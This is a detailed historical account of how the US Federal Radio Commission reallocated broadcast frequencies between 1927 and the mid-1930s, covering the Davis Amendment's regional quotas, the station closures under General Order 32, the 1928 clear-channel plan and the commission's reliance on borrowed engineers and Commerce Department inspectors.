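In the hearings on individual requests, the commission notified every station already on the frequency that an applicant wanted, and at least one usually came to object. The contestants had to show their record of service and the programmes they could offer. An applicant could also win by showing that its state had less than its fair share of radio service, an argument that succeeded in a substantial number of cases. But the hearings produced only a limited number of changes, because there were no empty channels and improving one station's position usually worsened another's.

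The commissioners' tours of their zones led to broader changes. On 16 August 1927 the commission authorised each member to visit his own zone between 20 August and 4 October and take testimony about its stations. Bellows held hearings in Indianapolis, then went to Denver in place of Dillon, who was ill. After five days of hearings in Denver, the commission rearranged stations in the area from 1 November.

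By then signals were travelling farther in the longer nights, and the whistles had spread. On 14 November the commission issued General Order 19, which set aside the frequencies from 600 to 1,000 kilocycles to be kept free of interference. Stations in that band had until the end of December to clear their channels by sharing time, reducing power or controlling their frequencies better. If they could not agree, the commission would hold hearings to decide which could stay. It also moved many stations itself from 1 December. In its report, the commission called this the "clearing of 25 channels", apparently out of the 36 in that range that were open to American stations.

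The order changed the commission's policy. In June the commission had tried to spread the interference around, but it now protected one part of the band so that rural listeners could receive at least some stations clearly. It had not closed the stations it moved, so other parts of the band had to take them. White judges that the effort had only limited success.

The reallocation also gave new support to the charge of favouritism. In January 1928 Radio Broadcast went through the changes station by station. The commission had given WGY, General Electric's station in Schenectady, full time on its channel by moving another station off it. It had sent two stations belonging to Columbia, NBC's rival, to the unpopular higher frequencies and made them share a channel. The magazine found it "inescapable" that NBC's stations had done better than Columbia's. It defended the general policy because NBC's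 stations included most of the pioneers, which had served listeners well for years, but thought the commission should have demoted fewer Columbia stations.

Lafount, the new commissioner for the western zone, carried out the most thorough survey that winter. He travelled 8,206 miles and met 769 people representing 102 of his zone's 122 stations. He also interviewed 141 listeners and 96 people who wanted licences, and analysed the programmes of 100 stations. The commission changed many assignments in the zone from 1 March 1928 and said that later reports showed a "vast improvement" in reception. It did not say how many of those reports came from listeners, and Lafount had spoken to more than five times as many people from stations as listeners.

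Complaints from the South were harder to settle by moving stations. In August 1927 Bullard published a letter denying that the commission discriminated against the region. The South had fewer stations than its share when the commission took over, and fewer people there had applied for licences. Most of the 32 new stations the commission approved by June 1928 were in the southern zone. This partly answered the complaints, but the commission had to fit each new station into a band it had already described as full.

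## The Davis Amendment and its regional quotas

The commission could give the South more stations only by taking frequencies, hours or power from other regions. In March 1928 Congress told it to do so. Southern and western members attached a rule, written by Representative Davis of Tennessee, to the law that extended the commission's licensing powers by a year. The law took effect on 28 March. The rule entitled each of the five zones to equal radio facilities, and each state to a share of its zone's facilities in proportion to its population. The commission tried to apply the rule until 1934, when the FCC took over the job.

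### Stations and power in 1928

The figures in the table supported the southern complaint. They date from April 1928, before the commission had rearranged any stations to comply with the amendment. Industry representatives totalled the stations and authorised power for a hearing that month, and the Federal Radio Commission's *Second Annual Report* (1928) reprinted their figures along with its own for population and area.

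| Zone | Population (millions) | Area (square miles) | Stations | Power (watts) | Watts per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (Northeast) | 27.4 | 129,110 | 127 | 217,985 | 8.0 |
| Second (Pennsylvania to Michigan) | 28.1 | 247,517 | 119 | 113,235 | 4.0 |
| Third (South) | 28.1 | 761,895 | 103 | 86,485 | 3.1 |
| Fourth (Midwest) | 26.8 | 658,148 | 210 | 186,830 | 7.0 |
| Fifth (West) | 11.3 | 1,774,437 | 134 | 83,960 | 7.5 |

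The South had the fewest stations and the least power for its population. Illinois alone had 91,940 watts, more than all eleven southern states together, and New York State had 163,250. South Carolina had 90. Because the southern zone was also nearly six times as large as the first, it had only about a fifteenth as much power per square mile. (The commission's own summary for June 1928 puts the South even lower, at 59,535 watts. That must be a mistake, because the state lists in the same report give Tennessee, Texas, Oklahoma and North Carolina 63,230 watts between them.)

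The West, by contrast, had almost as much power per person as the Northeast and more stations per person than any other zone. Its problem was that many of its people lived far from any station. Western members of Congress also had a reason to vote with the South, because equal shares for each zone would give 11 million westerners as much as 27 or 28 million people in the East.

The commission attributed the South's small share to history, but its preference for established stations would have let the regions that had started early keep the best channels. The Radio Act required the commission, in general terms, to serve every state fairly. After a year under that instruction, southern members of Congress wanted one too specific for the commission to avoid through interpretation.

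### The text and the arguments over it

Under Davis's amendment, the people of every zone were "entitled to equality of radio broadcasting service, both of transmission and of reception". The amendment required the licensing authority to allocate licences, frequencies, hours of operation and station power equally among the zones, as nearly as possible, "when and in so far as there are applications therefor". Within a zone, each state was to receive a fair share of these according to its population. The commission was to do this by granting or refusing licences and renewals, and by changing stations' hours and power.

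If a zone did not apply for its full share, the commission could lend the remainder to applicants from other zones, but only on 90-day licences that stated the loan was temporary. The amendment also counted each station against the state where it had its studio, even if its transmitter stood in another state. Otherwise, a big-city station could have put its transmitter across a state line and used up the neighbouring state's share.

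Support for the amendment depended more on region than on party. Representative White supported it. Commissioner Orestes Caldwell, Representative Emanuel Celler of New York, David Sarnoff of RCA and the National Association of Broadcasters opposed it. Dill had doubts about the wording, and the commissioners soon disagreed over what it meant.

Davis set out much of his case in a letter to the commission on 6 April. He called the amendment "constructive and not destructive" and thought it fair and technically workable. He argued mainly against the broadcasting networks, then called chains. Chain stations in different cities carried the same programme at the same time, so he saw no reason to give each of them a clear channel and high power, which he thought would crowd out stations with programmes of their own. He proposed that chain stations share a very few frequencies, and he wanted no station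 anywhere to use more than 10,000 watts.

The technology was not ready for the sharing of frequencies that Davis wanted. The commission's experiments had convinced it that matching the carriers of stations on one channel was not yet practicable on a wide scale. Radio Broadcast, which favoured high power, accused Davis of calling qualified engineers liars. It also argued that a 10,000-watt station caused as much interference as a 50,000-watt one but would not reach many rural listeners. The magazine overstated the point about interference, since a stronger signal does spill further into neighbouring channels, as Davis said. But a clear channel had no other station on it to suffer interference, and distant listeners needed the extra power, so the cap Davis wanted would have hurt farmers in the South and West most.

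Louis Raycroft, vice president of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, made a better objection at the commission's hearing on 23 April, pointing out that the amendment was unequal on its own terms. Texas, with some 5.4 million people, was due 3.9 per cent of the country's radio facilities. California, which was smaller and had a million fewer people, was due 8.2 per cent. This was because California belonged to a thinly populated zone, so each Californian counted for about two and a half Texans. Raycroft also compared Davis's state with Dill's. Tennessee, with about 2.5 million people, was due less than 1.8 per cent, and Washington, with 1.6 million, more than 2.8 per cent.

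Congress could have avoided this by dividing facilities among all the states by population. The South would still have gained, because it had nearly a quarter of the population and only an eighth of the power. But the West's share would have shrunk, and such an amendment would probably have had fewer western votes.

### Why equal shares were hard to apply

The zones had roughly equal populations, apart from the fifth, but Congress had ignored their area. Radio Broadcast noted that the fifth zone had about thirteen times the area of the first and was now supposed to have the same power. The Federal Radio Commission made the same complaint to Congress. Radio service depends first on distance, so the same number of stations with the same power will serve a small zone much better than a large one. Equality "of transmission" and equality "of reception" were therefore different goals. If every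 zone had equal numbers of stations and equal power, listeners in the Rocky Mountains would still hear far less than listeners in New England.

The equality rule also limited the larger zones to the number of stations that the smaller ones could fit. Engineers advising the commission found this when they planned the regional channels, on which moderate-power stations in different parts of the country would broadcast at the same time. Locations in the first and second zones were on average less than 500 miles apart, too close for both zones to use the same regional channel at night, so each zone could use only 18 of the 36 channels. The other three zones were larger and farther apart, and might in some cases have shared all 36. But the law required the zones to be equal, so the engineers gave these three 18 slots each as well. The South, the Midwest and the West together lost at most 54 full-time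 station slots, assuming interference would have allowed all three to use every channel.

The quotas were also hard to meet because licences, frequencies, hours and power all had to be equal at once. If three stations in Ohio took turns on one channel, they used one frequency and one station's worth of hours but held three licences. To keep the number of licences equal, the commission would have had to set up a similar arrangement in every other zone, and in proportion among the states. A station in New York could in principle have handed its frequency to one in California late in the evening, when New Yorkers were going to bed, but the hours had to balance too. The commission wanted to use such time differences, and also to put more southern stations on the channels shared with Canada, because their distance from Canada made interference less likely, but it found that neither plan fitted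 easily with "mathematical equality".

The lending clause gave the Commission almost no flexibility in practice, because few areas had facilities to spare.

The commissioners also disagreed about when the equality was due. Four believed Congress wanted the whole band reallocated immediately. Robinson, the new chairman, thought the amendment set a policy for the future. He relied on the phrase "when and in so far as there are applications", and believed the commission should move towards equality in steps, as stations and would-be stations applied for changes. His reading would have spared owners and listeners a second upheaval within eighteen months. But the majority had a good answer. Licences ran for only a month or two, and about 700 stations had already applied for renewal, so the commission had applications on file for practically every frequency in use.

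They also disagreed over whether two half-time stations sharing time in one zone balanced a single full-time station in another, or counted as two licences against one. The published totals for the engineers' 1928 plan show how much difference the counting method could make.

### The engineers' plan: 340 stations or 685

The commission asked a group of radio engineers how to apply the amendment and received their memorandum on 30 March, two days after the amendment became law. The engineers proposed three classes of channel. A few powerful stations would each have a channel to themselves, so that distant listeners could hear them without whistles caused by other stations. On a second group of channels, two or three stations of about 500 watts would operate at the same time in different regions. On the last four channels, many stations of about 100 watts would each serve one town. Each zone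 would have the same number of places in each class.

The engineers offered two versions, one with 50 exclusive channels and 36 regional ones, and the other with 30 and 56. On 6 April a larger conference of engineers, chaired by J. H. Dellinger of the Bureau of Standards, chose the first version and doubled the number of local places. Dellinger became the commission's chief engineer that August.

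Accounts of the plan give very different totals, because some count full-time places on the air and others count stations:

| Total | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 30 March memorandum, version with 50 exclusive channels | Full-time places: 10 exclusive, 18 regional and 20 local in each zone |
| 270 | 30 March memorandum, version with 30 exclusive channels | Full-time places: 6, 28 and 20 in each zone |
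| 340 | Conference of 6 April | Full-time places: 10, 18 and 40 in each zone |
| 630 | Dellinger's reply to critics, 23 April | Stations, if all regional and local ones broadcast half the time |
| 685 | Radio Broadcast | Stations, with some on full time, some on half and some on a third |

The last three totals describe the same plan. Radio Broadcast listed 137 stations for each zone: 10 powerful ones and 9 of 500 watts on full time, 18 of 500 watts on half time, 40 of 250 watts on half time, and 60 of 250 watts on a third of the time. The 18 stations fill 9 full-time places, the 40 fill 20, and the 60 fill another 20. With the 19 full-time stations, that makes 68 full-time places in each zone, or 340 in the country.

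The magazine used the larger total to argue that the plan was not drastic. Nearly all of the 693 stations that existed in April 1928 could in theory have stayed. The smaller total better shows what owners would have lost, because a station cut to a third of its hours would have had much less to offer listeners or advertisers. It is also very close to the 332 stations that would have remained after the 400 closures the commission had thought necessary in May 1927. The engineers' plan would have let more stations survive only by making most of them share broadcasting hours.

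Dellinger himself called time-sharing inherently uneconomic, because several owners paid for transmitters, studios and staff to fill the hours of one station. He accepted it as the only way to keep the existing stations without the whistles.

The associations of broadcasters, manufacturers and dealers asked for something gentler. Their joint memorandum for the hearing on 23 April set out three ways to equalise licences. The commission could allow 110 stations in each zone, which would eliminate many, or 140, which would keep the national total at about 700. It could also raise every zone to the 208 stations that, by their count, the fourth zone had, but the resulting total of 1,040 was impossible. The associations preferred 140, with a gradual move towards 110, and wanted as few changes as possible at the start.

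Dellinger replied that the associations had divided up licences and power and had "sidestepped the real problem", which was how many stations could use one frequency at once. He had some support from the associations' own side. Asked at the hearing what reception people could expect outside a station's local area, a supporter of their memorandum said none. But the associations had a point about disruption. Every reassignment cost somebody money and could end in court, and the engineers had not tried to say which existing stations should get the places in their plan.

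### General Order 32: 164 stations to justify themselves

Before the commission could fix the zones' shares, it had to know roughly how many stations would remain. It began the cuts with 13 portable stations, which moved from town to town and interfered with nearby stations. It refused to license any after 1 July 1928, though two settled at fixed locations and continued as ordinary low-powered stations.

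On 25 May the commission issued General Order 32, which named 164 stations. It sent each owner a letter saying that it had examined his renewal application and did not find that granting it would serve the public interest. It would refuse the application unless he showed otherwise at a hearing in Washington on 9 July. The letter put the burden of proof on the owner, who would lose his licence if he did nothing, so the order was much cheaper to carry out than 164 separate prosecutions.

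The commission chose the stations partly on their records. Inspectors' reports and what it called a deluge of complaints suggested that many of these stations gave poor service or caused interference their owners could have prevented with fairly cheap equipment. In Providence, Rhode Island, Jacob Conn had used his station, WCOT, to run for mayor and attack his personal enemies.

But the list also followed the map:

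| Zone | Stations on 30 June 1928, without portables | Named in General Order 32 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 124 | 37 |
| Second | 111 | 31 |
| Third | 115 | 0 |
| Fourth | 200 | 91 |
| Fifth | 132 | 5 |

In Illinois, 38 of the 59 stations received the letter. The commission acknowledged that it had considered the need to cut back the overcrowded zones, especially the fourth. At least one of the South's 115 stations was very likely as badly run as the worst in Illinois, but the amendment protected southern stations because closing one would have taken the zone further below its share.

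After the July hearings the commission left 81 of the 164 stations alone, though it warned that they might still have to change frequency or hours. It cut the power of 12, put 4 on probation and kept 5 that had merged with other stations. The other 62 closed. The commission refused 26 of these after considering their evidence, 32 lost their licences because nobody came to defend them, and 4 gave theirs up. Most of the stations that closed were small and had little money. College and school stations suffered especially, since those that survived often had to share a channel with a commercial station and broadcast only by day.

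So more than half of the closures needed no decision on the merits. This suggests that the commission could have removed some weak stations in 1927 just by making every owner come to Washington and defend his licence. The commission had also feared lawsuits, but by late October 1928 only three owners had gone to court over its decisions. The fear may still have been reasonable, because the commission had started with the stations least able to afford lawyers and had not tried to close a large group of well-financed ones.

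The closures left about 620 stations, still far more than the 340 places in the engineers' plan.

### General Order 40: the reallocation of November 1928

During July and August Caldwell and Pickard, with help from Lafount, worked on a complete new set of assignments. The commission had complete plans in hand several times, only for them to fail to win a majority. In the end four commissioners agreed, and on 30 August the commission issued General Order 40, which divided the 90 American channels as follows:

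| Channels | Use | Greatest power |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Clear channels, 8 for each zone | 25,000 watts, or 50,000 as an experiment |
| 35 | Regional, in equal shares for the zones and usually with two or three stations on each | 1,000 watts |
| 5 | Regional, open to all five zones | 1,000 watts |
| 4 | High-powered regional, for stations in two or more zones | 5,000 watts |
| 6 | Local, open to all five zones | 100 watts |

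Robinson voted against it. Besides objecting to doing everything at once, he thought the power limit on the clear channels should be 10,000 watts, the limit Davis had proposed.

The order kept the engineers' main idea, that some channels should have only one station at night, but it provided 40 such channels when the engineers had said at least 50 were needed. The commission explained that it had made concessions to the number and character of the existing stations. Radio Broadcast pointed out that ten exclusive channels in each zone would have left room for General Electric's WGY and for other leading stations elsewhere. With eight, the first zone had more strong candidates than channels, and the commission was soon in court with General Electric.

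Eight clear channels were a large gain for the South. Stations in Nashville, Atlanta, Charlotte, San Antonio, Dallas and Fort Worth, New Orleans and Shreveport, and Birmingham and Tulsa now had frequencies on which few or no other stations could interfere with them at night. The zone had so many claimants that pairs of stations had to take turns on four of the eight channels.

The zones were slightly less equal than the list suggests. One of the second zone's clear channels went to KYW, a powerful station in Chicago, in the fourth zone. The lending clause allowed such arrangements temporarily, and this one lasted until 1934. KYW then had to leave its established audience and move about 700 miles to Philadelphia to satisfy the zone rule.

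The commission published each station's assignment on 10 September. Later that month it began letting stations test their new frequencies after midnight, and most of the country's stations changed frequency at 3 a.m. Eastern time on 11 November. To address Davis's complaint about the chains, the commission had also ordered on 8 September that stations carrying the same chain programme on clear channels be at least 300 miles apart, except for one hour each evening. Listeners protested so strongly at the prospect of losing popular programmes that the commission postponed the order until February 1929.

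The commission expected the new plan to make excellent reception possible on 80 per cent of the channels. The trade magazine *Radio Retailing* later sent questionnaires to dealers in every state. *Broadcasting in America*, a report of February 1929, reported that, judging by their answers and other information, conditions were on the whole "much improved". The dealers had an interest in reporting good reception because they sold receivers, and Orestes Caldwell, who had helped to draw up the plan, had also helped to found the magazine. Still, the engineering would lead one to expect an improvement, since the commission had reserved nearly half the band for stations that would mostly have a channel to themselves after dark. For the first time, many rural listeners could count on hearing a station without the whistle of interference.

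The improvement left the smaller stations worse off. The commission conceded that on the remaining channels whistles would spoil reception everywhere except close to each station. Clear channels became valuable, while dozens of low-powered stations crowded onto each local channel. Davis had wanted to break up the advantages of the big broadcasters, but the reallocation spread those advantages across the country and did little to reduce them.

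### General Order 92 and the quota unit

General Order 40 gave each zone the same number of clear channels, but the commission still had no way to tell whether the zones were equal overall. It could compare licences, channels, hours or power, and a state could be over its share by one measure and under it by another. On 17 June 1930 the commission issued General Order 92, which replaced the four measures with one. The order gave every station a value in quota units, depending mainly on its power and hours of operation. The highest value was 5. By late 1933 the lowest was 0.01, and the commission was working towards a national total of 400 units, or 80 for each zone.

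The unit made the amendment much easier to administer, because a clerk could add up a state's units and see whether a new station would put the state over its limit. But it also changed the rule. Congress had asked for equality in each of the four things, and the commission now let extra power in one zone make up for fewer licences or shorter hours.

A state's quota followed from its share of the zone's population:

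State quota = 80 × (state population ÷ zone population)

Illinois and Indiana, neighbours in the fourth zone, show how the amendment worked. The government estimated the zone's 1928 population at 26,786,192. The last two rows use the commission's findings in a case between a station in Gary, Indiana, and two in Chicago.

| | Illinois | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Population, 1928 estimate | 7,396,000 | 3,176,000 |
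| Share of the fourth zone | 27.6% | 11.9% |
| Quota out of 80 units | 22.1 | 9.5 |
| Commission's finding | 12.49 units (55%) over | 2.08 units (22%) under |
| Units in use, approximately | 35 | 7.4 |

The figures are consistent. If 12.49 units was 55 per cent of Illinois's quota, the quota was about 22.7 units. That is slightly more than the 1928 population would give, presumably because the commission had switched to the 1930 census.

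The Commission used the imbalance to justify closing the two Chicago stations, which shared a frequency, and giving that frequency to the Gary station. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1933. The change moved both states closer to their quotas but made less difference to listeners, because Gary is close to Chicago. A few years later, when the amendment no longer applied, the Gary station moved to Chicago.

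The formula was awkward for states with small populations. If a full-time clear-channel station counted for the maximum of 5 units, a single one would put any state with less than a sixteenth of its zone's population over its quota. Utah, with a quota of about 3.8 units, was over because KSL in Salt Lake City held one of the West's eight clear channels. KSL's signal was useful far beyond Utah, especially at night, but the commission counted all of the station's units against Utah because its studio was there.

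### How equal the zones became, and the repeal

At the end of 1933 the first and second zones were below 80 units and the other three were above. In 1928 the Northeast had two and a half times the South's power, but by the commission's measure it now had less than its share. This was largely because the two eastern zones were small and already crowded, so the commission could not add many stations there without causing interference. In the larger zones it could place new stations hundreds of miles from any others on the same frequency.

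States varied much more than zones in how far they were from their quotas. Florida was the furthest over, by 107 per cent, and Wyoming the furthest under, by 59 per cent. These percentages make the differences look larger than they were, because both quotas were small. On the 1928 population figures, Florida's quota was about 4 units and it was using a little over 8. Wyoming's was about 1.75, and it was using perhaps 0.7. Illinois had been 55 per cent over its quota, but its surplus of 12.49 units was almost three times Florida's.

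By then the rule was restricting the regions that had asked for it. The South, the Midwest and the West were all over their quotas, so a new station there would make the inequality worse, even if it interfered with no other station. The East was under its quota and had a legal claim to more stations, but little room for them.

Congress kept the amendment when it created the FCC in 1934, but allowed the agency to license stations of up to 100 watts outside the quotas if they caused no interference. This helped small towns but not sparsely populated areas, where a 100-watt station would reach few people.

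The FCC soon asked for full repeal. In May 1935 its chairman wrote to the Senate committee responsible for radio that the amendment was "contrary to natural laws". He explained that it had concentrated frequencies in centres of population and restricted states with few people, even where there was room for more stations. The large zones lacked service, while the small ones had ample service. He also said that the amendment was very difficult to administer and could not produce equality of service.

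The commission had already warned Congress about the difference in area in October 1928, before the first reallocation under the amendment took effect. The South's position had changed since then. In 1928 southern members could point to a single northern state with more power than their whole region. By the mid-1930s the South had its eight clear channels and more than its quota of units, and its broadcasters had more to gain from ending the limits than from keeping them.

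Congress repealed the amendment on 5 June 1936. The number of stations rose modestly afterwards, but the FCC left most of the November 1928 plan in place, including the division into clear, regional and local channels.

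## Borrowed engineers and the Commerce Department's inspectors

To carry out its reallocations and quotas, the commission needed engineers in Washington to work out which stations would interfere with each other, and inspectors around the country to measure whether stations kept to their licensed frequencies. On 1 July 1928, more than a year after it had moved almost every station in the country, it had two engineers on its payroll. It relied on the Commerce Department for inspections until 1932.

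### Engineers on loan

At first the commission's technical knowledge came mainly from three of its members, Bullard, Dillon and Orestes Caldwell. By the end of November 1927 Bullard and Dillon were dead, and the commission could not easily hire specialists to replace their expertise. Its appropriations for engineers did not become available until July 1928, according to its third annual report (Federal Radio Commission, 1929).

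So the commission borrowed engineers, mostly from other parts of the government. Under this arrangement, called a detail, an employee works for the borrower but normally stays on the lender's payroll.

| Engineer | Employer | Work for the commission | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. H. Dellinger | Bureau of Standards | General advice, then chief engineer from 1 August 1928 | Until 31 March 1929 |
| Stanford Hooper | Navy | High-frequency channels | Until 25 July 1928 |
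| Guy Hill | Army Signal Corps | Technical adviser, then acting chief engineer from 1 April 1929 | From 6 April 1928 |
| Tunis Craven | Navy | Assistant to Dellinger | From 27 August 1928 |

Dellinger ran the Bureau's radio section and helped the commission a good deal before he joined it. Hooper studied the frequencies above the broadcast band, which companies wanted for transoceanic telegraph services. Hill arrived on the day of Dellinger's conference on the Davis Amendment. Craven arrived three days before the commission issued General Order 40, too late to influence it much.

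The Federal Radio Commission also thanked five outside engineers and technical men who had advised it from time to time: John Hogan, Laurens Whittemore, Professor C. M. Jansky, R. S. McBride and Edgar Felix. It mentioned no fees. The advisers probably worked for nothing, at least until July 1928.

Some of these people had employers with an interest in the outcome. The armed forces were heavy users of radio. The commission counted 465 channels below the broadcast band. The government's own stations had 153 of them and foreign stations had 66, which left 246 for the commission to assign. The Navy also used high frequencies, so Hooper was advising on how to divide frequencies that his own service needed.

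Whittemore's position was more awkward. Stewart (1929), in the collection *Radio*, lists him as a member of the engineering staff of American Telephone and Telegraph. The company leased the networks the lines that carried their programmes, and the networks' biggest stations stood to gain from clear channels. But his employer probably did not determine the advice the commission received, because Dellinger, a government scientist, also wanted clear channels, and the commission's own experience with whistles also supported them.

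The commission had more trouble finding anyone to check its engineers' work. On 4 September 1928 Dellinger sent engineers a memorandum on the principles of the new allocation. Three days later he issued an analysis by Hogan, who supported the memorandum and congratulated the commission on having "withstood criticism". Hogan was a well-known consulting engineer, but he had been one of the commission's advisers, so his review was hardly independent. Radio was a small field. Whittemore, Hooper and C. B. Jolliffe, later the commission's chief engineer, had all worked for the American delegation to the international radio conference of 1927.

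### A division of its own

Dellinger agreed to be chief engineer only for a limited time. His division had 5 people on 1 July 1928, a month before he took over, and 16 a year later. Only two of the first five were engineers, so these totals evidently included clerks or draughtsmen. One section dealt with broadcasting, another with frequencies outside the broadcast band, and a third with statistics, drawings and clerical work.

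The engineers spent much of their time on applications. For each one they checked, in order, that the proposed frequency complied with international rules, that the station met the commission's engineering principles, and that it would not interfere with existing services. They then wrote a memorandum. The commission received 6,927 applications in the year to June 1929, or about 23 per working day in a six-day week. The engineers also testified at hearings and planned how to allocate frequencies to new uses such as aviation.

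Dellinger left on 31 March 1929, less than five months after the reallocation took effect. Pickard and Orestes Caldwell, the plan's main authors on the commission, had resigned in January and February. During the period covered by its third report, the commission made 54 changes of frequency, 162 of power and 31 of operating hours, and most of the plan's designers were gone for much of that time.

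Hill, an Army officer, replaced Dellinger but was also on loan. In November 1929 the commission complained that only borrowed engineers had ever held the post. It asked Congress to create a permanent position with a salary that matched the job's importance.

Jolliffe, who was in charge by 1930, had also come from the Bureau of Standards, where he was a physicist. Unlike Dellinger, he stayed, and in late 1932 he attended the international radio conference in Madrid as the commission's chief engineer and one of the four American delegates.

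Even with a larger budget in 1927, the commission might have struggled to recruit experienced engineers, because Congress renewed its licensing powers for only a year at a time. When Congress dropped that limit, Louis Caldwell wrote that engineers and lawyers could now take jobs without fearing that their positions would disappear after a year. An Army or Navy officer could accept a post that might not last more easily than a civilian could, because he had a career to go back to.

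A permanent division could also build up its own technical standards. By 1931 the commission was publishing the empirical standards its engineers relied on when testifying at hearings (Federal Radio Commission, 1931), so an applicant could see in advance what the engineers were likely to say about a proposed station.

But the commission still depended on companies for knowledge of new technology. In the early 1930s it had too little data to decide which services should have the very high frequencies. The Federal Radio Commission (1933) reported that it could get the data only from licensees experimenting with those frequencies. It therefore licensed 87 of them to run 169 experimental stations, and refused to authorise any commercial use of frequencies above 30,000 kilocycles in the continental United States. This way the commission could learn from the companies without letting them establish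 commercial services it might later have to move.

### Engineering as a defence against politics

The historian Hugh Slotten, who wrote *Radio and Television Regulation* (2000), argues that the engineers' views prevailed because important commissioners expected technical reasoning to spare them bitter political arguments. Congress had not defined the "public interest", so engineers could take it to mean the best service that was technically possible. Messere's *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927* summarises this argument and adds that some commissioners described the reallocation as a fundamentally technical problem.

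The commission's publicity for the 1928 plan supports Slotten. On the day most stations changed frequency, Orestes Caldwell issued a long statement stressing that engineering experts had created the plan. He was less solemn elsewhere, saying that Congress had "handed us a lemon" and that the commission had made lemonade. Dellinger explained the plan to newspaper readers, advising them to write the old and new dial settings side by side, and analysed it for engineers in their professional journal.

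Messere finds Slotten's argument attractive but not fully supported. He points out that the commission's reports for 1930 and 1931 contain much more complex engineering data than the 1928 order. The commission also replaced its first way of measuring equality with the quota unit, which took more factors into account and suggested that true equality could not be achieved.

This reply is weak because it shows only that the engineering behind the 1928 plan was fairly crude. Commissioners could have hidden political choices behind crude engineering as easily as behind good engineering. The quota unit may even support Slotten's argument, because it turned a political demand from the South and West into a calculation.

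The commissioners' changes to the engineers' plan are harder for Slotten to explain. To keep more of the existing stations, they provided fewer clear channels than the engineers had asked for. Messere notes that they had decided not to close any station as a result of the new allocation. So when good engineering would have forced too many owners off the air, the commissioners compromised. They valued technical arguments more for defending decisions than for reaching them.

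It had limited success as a defence. Stations began to protest as soon as the commission announced the plan, and the commission had to schedule hearings for several hundred cases. Many said that the plan did not provide the equality Congress had ordered, a complaint about law and fairness that an engineer could not settle.

Engineers could predict who would hear a whistle under each plan, but not how much a farmer's distant reception was worth compared with a small town's own station. Technical rules also affected some owners more than others. Messere raises the possibility that only commercial stations could afford the equipment the stricter standards required, which would help explain why so many non-profit stations disappeared. He acknowledges that historians have not generally accepted this.

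### Terrell's inspectors

For years before the commission existed, the Radio Division had inspected ships to make sure they carried working radio equipment. William Terrell's field staff did this work, and several of their district offices were in customhouses. In one year of the late 1920s, according to Radio Broadcast, they also tested 2,983 applicants for commercial operators' licences and 5,687 amateurs.

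The division grew quickly after 1927, and most of the new work was measuring frequencies:

| Year to 30 June | Field staff | Inspections of ships' radio | Frequency measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 63 | 10,735 | None recorded |
| 1928 | 78 | 10,752 | None recorded |
| 1929 | 95 | 13,235 | 22,450 |
| 1930 | 131 | 14,360 | 45,695 |
| 1931 | 140 | 15,152 | 76,447 |
| 1932 | 159 | 14,477 | 97,611 |
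| 1933 | 117 | 11,234 | 74,793 |

The table helps explain why the 1927 rule requiring stations to stay within half a kilocycle of their frequency had so little effect. In June 1927 the division had 63 people in the field nationwide, and they were already making more than 10,000 ship inspections a year. The division recorded no programme of frequency measurements until two years later.

An inspector can measure a station's frequency by mixing its carrier with a signal of known frequency and measuring the pitch of the resulting tone. If the known signal is at 700 kilocycles and the tone is 300 cycles, the station is 300 cycles above or below 700 kilocycles.

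This method requires an accurate reference. The Bureau of Standards, another part of the Commerce Department, provided one to the stations themselves by transmitting signals of exactly known frequency at scheduled times, which a station could use to check its own transmitter. By 1931 it had been doing this for eight years, according to the Heinl Report (1931), a radio industry newsletter.

Terrell's division also built a network of monitoring stations so that it could measure distant transmitters without visiting them. *Government Monitoring Service*, an article in the magazine Radio Doings, describes the main station at Grand Island, Nebraska, and says that the division planned to tell stations immediately when they strayed. By 1933 there were six more monitoring stations, in or near Boston, Baltimore, Atlanta, Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago. The inspectors also had eight cars equipped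 to measure a station's signal strength at any place, which helped show how far the station could serve listeners or interfere with other stations.

Stations did become steadier. Of the 367 that the division measured in February 1931, 27 per cent were within 100 cycles of their assigned frequency, up from 15 per cent in January and just over 10 per cent in December. *Stations Improve Stability* (1931), in Broadcasters' News Bulletin, reported these figures, which are Terrell's own and do not separate the effect of monitoring from that of better transmitters. Even two stations within 100 cycles of the same assigned frequency could be almost 200 cycles apart, about four times the difference at which the whistle disappears. The commission later made broadcasters install their own approved frequency monitors, which the Federal Radio Commission (1932) credited with reducing interference.

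### The path of an application and a complaint

In 1929 an applicant for a licence sent his form to the Radio Division, which passed it to the commission. The commission had separate receiving desks for broadcasting, ships and everything else. A clerk recorded the application, gave it a number and checked that it was in order. Many were sent back at this stage, for example because the applicant had not signed properly or the company had foreign directors. The clerk then prepared a sheet listing the terms of any existing licence and the changes the applicant wanted.

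The engineers wrote their memorandum, and the lawyers reviewed any legal questions. A transfer desk tracked the file as it moved between the commission's divisions and the Commerce Department. Applications for aircraft stations also went to the department's airways division, which checked that they fitted aviation policy.

The five commissioners then decided each case themselves. If they approved an application, the licence section prepared the licence and the Radio Division sent it to the applicant. If they had doubts, they offered a hearing. In the year to June 1929 the commission mailed hearing notices to 1,744 applicants, and it refused most of those who did not ask for a hearing or failed to appear.

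Complaints took a less regular route. A listener or a rival station might write to the commission, whose lawyers recorded the complaint and decided whether to investigate. To find out whether a station was on the wrong frequency, the commission needed a measurement from the Radio Division. Sometimes the inspector would find that two stations were causing a whistle even though both were obeying the half-kilocycle rule. The commission would then have to move one of them or tighten the rule.

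If a station broke the rules, the commission could hold a hearing, revoke the station's licence or refuse to renew it. Only the Justice Department could prosecute the owner, and only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the operator's licence. One badly run station could therefore require action from the commission and two departments.

By July 1929 the commission had its own investigation division of two people to look into complaints about interference and programmes and to check applicants' statements. It said that the Radio Division's "police work" had never fully covered these tasks. But two people could do little in a country with about 600 broadcasting stations and thousands of other transmitters.

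The outcomes for the year to June 1932 suggest that the commission used its investigations of broadcasters mostly to correct them. Its lawyers looked into 242 complaints against broadcasting stations that were not purely technical. They found 113 of them unjustified. In 63 cases the station fixed the problem, and in 11 it received a warning. Another 36 cases led to formal hearings, and 19 were still open. None had led directly to the loss of a licence, whereas 69 of the 159 investigations of amateurs had ended with the amateur giving up his licence or the commission revoking it. Many of the amateurs were operating without a proper operator's licence, which was easier to prove than most complaints against a broadcaster.

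### The transfer of 1932

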